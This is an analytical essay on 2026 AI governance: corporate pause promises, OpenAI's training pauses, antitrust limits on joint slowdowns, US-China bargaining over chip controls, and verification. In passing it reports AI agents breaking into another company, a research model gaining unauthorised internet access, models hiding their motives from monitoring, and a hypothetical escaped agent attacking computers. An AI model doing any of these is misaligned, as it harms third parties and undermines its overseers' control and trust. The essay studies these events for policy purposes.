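The third version of the policy, in February 2026, dropped it. Anthropic now promises to delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead over competitors.

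Anthropic has defended the change on grounds of flexibility and competition. Amodei thinks fixed rules like those in the old policy make a company spend its effort on requirements that matter little and miss some of the biggest risks. Anthropic also cited competition in June as its reason for not pausing alone.

The argument from flexibility supports rewriting the list of safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic gave up the promise to stop, because a company can promise to stop until it has a convincing case for safety without specifying what that case must contain. Anthropic's new promise takes roughly this form, with an exception for when rivals are close. The real reason for the exception must therefore be competition. Competition is a serious reason, but it applied just as much in 2023, when Anthropic made the original promise.

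Anthropic began publishing dated safety goals along with the new policy. According to the May edition of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company moved the deadline for the first phase of its most ambitious security research from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more basic protections. Anthropic explained the change openly, and it may well have been sensible, but it shows that a published goal does little to bind a company that can revise it.

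Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run, its best-known act of restraint, after it had dropped the promise, and no published rule seems to have required the delay. Whether a company slows down may depend more on who runs it and what they have recently seen than on its written policy. That is somewhat reassuring while Amodei is in charge, but competitors can't be sure that Anthropic will hold back next time.

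### What made OpenAI pause

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. On 18 August, four weeks after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Axios reported this in an article on the company's plan to rewrite its safety rules. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

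OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now runs frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers around them. A central system can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Reviewers must also approve a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

These pauses are evidence that a company can stop while its rivals keep going. But OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May and carried on, and it paused only after its agents had broken into another company and the public knew about it. Publicity may have prompted the pause, or the attack may have been much more alarming than the earlier signs.

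The first pause covered only part of OpenAI's training, and the second lasted 11 days. Both ended once the company had dealt with a particular failure. Amodei wants researchers to have a year or two to learn to recognise a model with hidden motives. A model that hides its motives successfully causes no incident, so a company would have no similar event forcing it to pause for that research.

### What readers of a risk report could not see

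Anthropic's risk reports, which argue in detail about how dangerous its models are, come closer to what disclosure advocates want than anything the state laws require. The company concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. In October, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

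METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That reason will stop holding as the models improve. METR gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

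METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer or competitor who compared companies by their published reports would therefore have rated Anthropic's monitoring too highly. SB 53 allows companies to withhold such examples, and there can be good reasons to do so, since publishing them might help attackers. But a company might be most inclined to withhold the evidence that would embarrass it.

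METR's access partly made up for this, because readers learned that the withheld examples were unfavourable. The access supports Amodei's case for putting evaluators inside companies and for a law requiring it. Without such a law, Anthropic can choose which reviewers to admit, and a less careful company can admit none.

### Does the policy serve Anthropic?

Chip controls weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors, while disclosure laws add little to its work because it already published most of what they require. Critics conclude that Anthropic is serving itself by asking for strict limits on foreign rivals and light duties at home. When Amodei proposed stronger rules in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that others would accuse him of locking in Anthropic's dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing.

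Some of Anthropic's conduct fits the accusation. It built limits into Fable 5 that stop the model from helping customers develop frontier language models. The company said it was worried about accelerating AI development, but critics suspected it wanted to avoid helping competitors. At first, users couldn't see when Fable had passed their request to a weaker model, but Anthropic changed this after complaints. Meanwhile, it kept using its own models for AI research. Calvin's charges include Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks, along with deals for $500 billion worth of compute.

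The best evidence for the critics is a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October. Calvin objected that the bill would override important parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei admitted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and six weeks later he wrote that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Public criticism may have improved the company's position, though the public saw the bill only because somebody leaked it.

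The Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", which appeared on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It had more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) names the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among the signers. The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite Anthropic's dropped promise to pause. Some signers were safety researchers and others want AI to advance faster, so they are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

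Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up money for safety. It does not sell to companies based in China, where it would have plenty of customers. Its filters against biological weapons are aggressive enough to cost it business. It withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April and waited until June to offer the public a model of similar ability, with safeguards. It backed SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, and Amodei says it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. He also mentions a dispute with the US Department of War and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

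Anthropic's willingness to give up revenue is a good reply to the charge that it cares only about profit, but a weaker reply to the charge that it is racing, because a company can give up revenue without slowing down. Refusing Chinese customers doesn't delay the next model. Holding back Mythos Preview delayed its release, but Anthropic could still use it internally. Of the measures Anthropic has taken, only the postponed training run and the 14-day wait directly delay more capable models, and both date from November.

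Anthropic's self-interest is a poor reason to reject chip controls, since outsiders can check the arguments for them using figures from other sources. It matters more in judging the company's promises, because nobody can verify today whether Anthropic will slow down in 2028.

Amodei's strategy gives Anthropic an incentive to keep up with its competitors. He told Calvin that a company practising the race to the top has far more influence if it is at the frontier. By that reasoning, Anthropic would lose both sales and influence over other developers' safety practices if it delayed for long, so it should rarely want a long delay unless its competitors delay too.

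### How competition at home uses up the lead

Suppose three American companies could reach powerful AI in January, March and April 2027, and the best Chinese company would get there in October. The leading American company would be nine months ahead of the Chinese one, so if all three American companies delayed by six months, the leader would still get there three months before the Chinese company.

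| Who delays by six months | First powerful AI | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | January | None |
| The leader | March | 2 months |
| The leader and the second company | April | 3 months |
| All three | July | 6 months |

The date depends on which company gets there first, so most of the benefit comes only when the last of the three agrees to delay. That company also has the most to gain by refusing, because if the other two delay, it moves from third place to first, with a three-month lead.

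Anthropic's new promise does not solve this problem, even if every company adopts it. The leading company would wait two months for the second to catch up. Neither would then have a lead, so both could stop waiting, and a nine-month national lead would have produced only two months of delay.

The national lead may also shrink as the companies compete. Chinese developers can distil each strong model the companies rush out, and a company that hurries may neglect to secure its weights. Companies that fall behind at home lose customers and the revenue that pays for compute and safety research.

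### The antitrust obstacle

The companies could try to agree on a delay among themselves, but this would be legally risky in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to limit output. A joint promise to hold back better products for six months looks a lot like that kind of agreement. Violations can be crimes, and customers who suffer losses can sue for three times the amount.

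Good intentions may not protect companies from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to compete on price, and argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for public safety, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that agreed to slow down would be making a similar argument. They could say they were responding to a danger in the product, not protecting their prices, but few general counsels would want to test that distinction in court.

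Companies have safer options. Each can decide on its own to slow down, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, and say publicly that it hopes others will follow. They can share safety research more easily than launch dates. They may also lobby together for a law that slows all of them, and such lobbying is generally protected even when the law would reduce competition. The employees' letter and Amodei's November proposals take this approach.

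The government could instead approve an agreement between companies. The Defense Production Act already allows it to sponsor some voluntary agreements for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. Officials would have to watch the companies' meetings closely, since companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop could also use the meetings to keep prices high or newcomers out. A law setting a common waiting period would need no private agreement and would bind even a company that preferred to race. In the example, it would bind all three American companies but not the Chinese one due in October.

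## Does restricting China help or hinder a joint slowdown?

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, so a slowdown much longer than America's lead over China needs China's consent. Amodei wants to seek that consent while keeping the chip controls. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), described Beijing's view by asking "what exactly does that cooperation look like" if Washington wants help with frontier safety while denying China frontier compute.

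### The bargain in numbers

In this example, each country either paces its frontier developers or races. The table gives a pair of scores for each outcome, with the United States first and China second. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Chip controls | US choice | If China paces | If China races |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pace | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| None | Race | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |
| In force | Pace | 6, 6 | 2, 5 |
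| In force | Race | 9, 0 | 4, 1 |

Without controls, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and score 2 each, although each would score 6 if both paced.

Controls make racing less rewarding for China. If the United States paces, China now scores 5 by racing and 6 by pacing, so it has no reason to cheat. The United States also risks less by pacing, because China can't get as far ahead when it is short of chips. But racing has become more rewarding for the United States. It now scores 4 if both countries race, so a deal gains it only 2 points, down from 4.

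Inspectors can make cheating less attractive. Suppose that when one country discovers the other cheating, it starts racing too. Let *T* be a country's score if it cheats and nobody notices, *R* its score if both keep the deal, and *P* its score if both race. Cheating stops paying once the chance of discovery exceeds

(*T* − *R*) ÷ (*T* − *P*).

The last row below adds a deal that freezes the gap between the two countries. This deal might be worth 7 to the United States and 3 to China.

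| Situation | Chance of discovery needed to deter the US | Chance needed to deter China |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 33% | 33% |
| Controls, with a deal that lets China draw level | 60% | None |
| Controls, with a deal that freezes the gap | 40% | 50% |

With these payoffs, controls make it easier to hold China to an equal deal but harder to hold the United States to one. A deal that freezes the gap would again give China a reason to cheat. China would still gain by signing, since permanent second place is worth 3 to it and losing the race is worth 1, unless its leaders think second place is hardly better than losing.

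### Trading throttling for pacing

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI industry in order to get a deal that binds both countries. The obvious way to throttle it is to limit China's access to chips, chipmaking machines and remote computing.

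In return, the United States would not carry out the threat, and the deal would not lock China into second place.

Such a threat would leave China worse off only if it raced. The present controls apply whatever China does about safety, so they also reduce what it can gain by pacing. Amodei would offer China an American slowdown but no more chips. China might still find that worth having, but it would have less reason to agree than if the offer also relaxed the controls.

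An equal slowdown can also leave China further behind in time. If China is nine months behind and both countries halve their speed, China will need eighteen months to reach the present American level. A common ceiling would let China catch up. If the United States stopped at an agreed level and China continued at its present speed, China would reach that level nine months after the United States did. China therefore has good reason to prefer the ceiling, while Amodei, who wants democracies to reach powerful AI first, has good reason to prefer the equal slowdown.

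A third possibility is for the two countries to share the result by jointly backing the world's best AI laboratory, as Goldstein and Salib proposed in an earlier essay. They argued that the winner of a race might gain unassailable military dominance, and that the loser could be annihilated in a war. A joint laboratory would remove that danger for both countries, but the United States would have to give up its lead.

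### How strong is the threat?

Evidence from November suggests China wants relief from the controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that stopping the "spiral of additional export controls" is very important for China. She thinks Chinese officials should negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team.

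Offering China more of the chips it can already buy would be a weaker inducement. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that China has ordered few H200s, the strongest Nvidia chips it can buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own. Washington would therefore probably have to offer stronger chips or better access to chipmaking machines, which are what supporters of the controls least want to give up.

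Congress may remove some of these rewards. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, the president could not offer Blackwell-class chips in a deal until the ban on selling them expired. The law would make the restriction more credible, but China would also have to believe that the restriction would end if it complied, and the ban would make that harder to promise.

In November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the latest chip rules. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire the same month. Restricting China's access to chips could therefore start a trade fight in which neither government discusses AI safety.

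### Does the threat undermine trust?

Goldstein and Salib have not always relied on threats. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argued that collaboration was the rational American response to DeepSeek's success in early 2025. Amodei had drawn the opposite conclusion and asked for stronger export controls.

In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke questions the common assumption that Beijing will not cooperate on frontier risks. She notes that Silicon Valley's leaders often cite China as the reason they have to race, although the strongest pressure seems to come from one another. If she is right, a deal with China would remove less of the pressure to race than those leaders suggest, and they may be overlooking a potential partner.

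An adversarial approach can also provoke the behaviour it is meant to prevent. A government that expects its rival to exploit any dependence will build its own chips, hide its capacity and turn inspectors away. The United States has tightened its controls repeatedly since 2022 without publicly offering to lift them in exchange for a slowdown, so Chinese leaders have little reason to believe that slowing down would end the controls.

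This is a serious drawback, but goodwill alone would not produce a deal either. In the table without controls, both countries race even if neither is hostile to the other. They need a way to ensure that neither gains by cheating, and the ability to restrict chips is one of the few such tools Washington has.

The Council on Foreign Relations favours pressure on China. It argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China is far less likely to accept limits on its own AI development than it was to accept the 2024 agreement with the United States that people, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That agreement required neither country to give up anything it wanted. China's leaders have also had no scare over AI comparable to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow achieved nothing of substance before that crisis, but within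 nine months of it the two governments had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

### What would a lead secure?

President Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins." The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises this view of AI as a zero-sum race, in which the first country to build something like AGI gains a lasting strategic advantage. The essay traces much of American export control policy to the idea that governments can control AI by restricting computing hardware, combined with a growing focus on targeting China.

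The American scores of 9 and 4 are too high if a lead secures less than Trump thinks. If a follower matches each new capability within a year and the leader gains nothing irreversible in the meantime, winning is like getting a new weapon slightly earlier, and the leader loses little by giving up a few months of its lead for a joint slowdown.

Amodei replies that AI that builds better AI could turn a short lead into a lasting one. The American lead has hardly grown since January 2025, but the past is a poor guide if AI research has only just begun to accelerate. The possibility of a lasting American lead also gives China a stronger reason to refuse any deal that keeps it behind.

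### How China answered the calls to slow down

Beijing responded to Amodei's September essay within two days. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called on everyone to work together and said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance. The commerce ministry took the essay as proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook.

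Researchers interviewed by the newspaper made more specific objections. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, pointed out that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Both objections are about who would slow down and who would benefit, so they don't show whether China would accept a deal on equal terms.

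Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had already examined Anthropic's June proposal for an option to pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) gives three practical reasons for doubt:

- Companies can train models covertly in private data centres, and outsiders can hardly detect new algorithms.
- Models may change several times while governments negotiate.
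- Thousands of startups, universities and open-source developers also work on AI, so a deal between the leading companies would not cover everyone.

The third reason is the weakest for a deal about frontier models, because most startups and universities cannot train them. It gets stronger as better methods reduce the compute that training requires.

The Fudan researchers also doubt Anthropic's motives. Anthropic filed confidentially to go public three days before it published the proposal, and it had reportedly sent engineers to help the US National Security Agency use its Mythos model for offensive hacking. The researchers add that Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance protects Americans but not foreigners. A Chinese official who believed this could reasonably see an American call for a pause as a competitive tactic. The researchers conclude that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities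 voluntarily.

Some evidence points the other way. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes China's AI regulations as the most extensive and detailed in the world, with mandatory registration and testing of models. China could probably enforce a waiting period on its own companies more easily than the United States could. Carnegie adds that either country might produce the next breakthrough in safety testing, and that both would gain by sharing it.

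Some Chinese suspicion of arms control predates AI. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a columnist recalls telling someone in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade to build up nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis. "That did not end well for the ..." the person replied. If Chinese leaders think the same way, they may see a joint slowdown as the start of China's decline.

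### What Trump and Xi agreed

Before the September summit in Washington, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued that AI safety needed time above all, and that the United States and China could start creating it at the meeting. The summit's results were more modest. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents.

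The channel could help in a crisis, for instance if an escaped AI agent attacked Chinese computers and Beijing mistook the attack for an American operation. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the new working groups.

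The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed a person should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government included this in its written statements after the talks. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports a broader agreement on minimum guardrails, and the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI.

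Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump publicly rejected global AI rules because they could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. Xi's position sounds more favourable to a slowdown, though keeping AI under human control does not necessarily require building it more slowly.

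Nothing the governments announced in either month limits a training run, requires a waiting period or lets one country inspect the other's data centres. The chip dispute also remained unresolved. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but did not expect it to change American strategy. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

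These talks are weak evidence about whether controls help or hinder a deal. China kept talking three days after new restrictions, so the controls don't rule out cooperation. But neither government publicly proposed a slowdown, so nobody has tested whether offering to ease the controls could secure one.

### How each side could check

A deal would need ways to find cheating, and each method misses something:

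| Method | What inspectors do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Compare factory and sales records with the chips at declared sites | Smuggled chips, and chips from factories that give inspectors false records |
| Visiting sites | Examine hardware and question staff | Undeclared sites, and secret military work that hosts keep from inspectors |
| Monitoring training runs | Check power use, network traffic and records of the computation | Small runs, better algorithms, and the use of existing models for AI research |

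AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that if inspectors combined digital records, staff interviews and physical access to the hardware, hiding an unapproved training run would be about as hard as taking off from an airport without the control tower noticing.

The comparison works well for declared sites, but an undeclared data centre is more like a private airstrip. Small errors in counting could leave room for one. The Ascend 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026 have about as much computing power as 690,000 H100s. If inspectors missed 5% of them, the equivalent of 34,500 H100s would remain hidden. At about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for each H100, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take

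10²⁶ ÷ (34,500 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2.9 million seconds, or about 34 days.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that. A hidden project would still need methods as good as Anthropic's, and inspectors might notice a site of that size from its electricity use or cooling. But counting chips to within 5% would not be enough on its own.

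Even at known sites, secrecy would complicate inspections. The Fudan researchers note that eight American technology companies agreed in May to deploy AI on the US military's classified networks. Neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors into such networks. Inspectors could also learn valuable secrets at ordinary sites, so the hosts would want checks that show how much a computer is doing without revealing how the model works.

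Monitoring large runs works better for checking compliance with a limit on training than with Amodei's waiting period, which requires audited records of all of a company's compute. Each government would have to trust such records from the other country's companies.

A pacing agreement can tolerate slower detection of cheating than a ban on a dangerous system can. Suppose both countries agree to work at half speed but one secretly works at full speed. It gains half a month of progress every month, so if inspectors take six months to notice, it gains three months. If China cheated, an American lead of 6 to 12 months could absorb that gain. If the United States cheated, China would fall three months further behind. An American lead therefore makes signing with imperfect verification safer for the United States and riskier for China.

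Governments could begin by testing the methods together. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits the experiment with helping arms control. American and Chinese experts could run a similar test, in which each side tries to detect a training run that the other has hidden in an ordinary data centre. They would learn how well the methods work before either country depended on them.

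Such a test may still need a crisis to start it. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), an explainer by the LessWrong user josefely, combines several verification methods in a scenario that begins after a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to change governments' minds. The 2026 incidents have led companies to pause training and presidents to set up a channel, but no government has proposed inspections in response.

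### Why a pause needs control of the chip supply

A pause requires knowing where the chips are. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would track them from the factory to a declared site. Export controls also rely on sales records, investigators who look for smugglers, and influence over the few companies that make advanced chips. The location tracking in the Chip Security Act could help inspectors too. A government without any of these would struggle to verify a pause quickly.

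But denying China chips can make the chips it has harder to count. An Nvidia chip that China buys openly, with a tracking device and an American sales record, is easier to find than one that was smuggled in or made in China. If controls drive China towards smuggling and domestic production, it may have fewer chips but more that foreigners can't count. Controls on chipmaking machines partly offset this, because they limit how many chips China can make.

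The best policy for a pause might therefore be to restrict the machines but sell China some chips with strict tracking. China would have to accept the tracking, and the United States would lose part of its compute advantage. Supporters of Amodei's plan would dislike that loss, since they want China to have less compute, even if outsiders can track it.

### Why pause advocates disagree about controls

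Advocates of a pause disagree about the controls largely because they expect different things from governments. Scher and colleagues want to control the chip supply as part of an agreement that binds both countries. Lifland would try hard for a deal first and work to slow China if the talks failed. Because a pause has to stop the Americans too, both see restricting China alone as at most a fallback or a source of pressure.

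Others accept that controls could provide leverage in negotiations over a pause but oppose them under present conditions. They argue that the Biden administration never intended to offer a pause when it imposed the controls, and that the Trump administration is even less interested in one. Without such an offer, they say, the controls mainly help one side race. They also argue that a deal requires trust as well as leverage, and that the controls reduce trust.

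In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global rules, which supports this view for now. An advocate of controls can answer that a later president might want a deal and would benefit from the leverage. But chip restrictions lose force as China builds its own factories, so that leverage may be worth much less by the time a new president takes office in 2029.

The disagreement also affects what campaigners ask for. Those who see chip controls as leverage can support them on condition that Washington offers China a deal, such as relief from some restrictions in exchange for inspections and a common limit on training. Campaigners who think Washington will only use the controls to race have reason to oppose them until it offers that deal.
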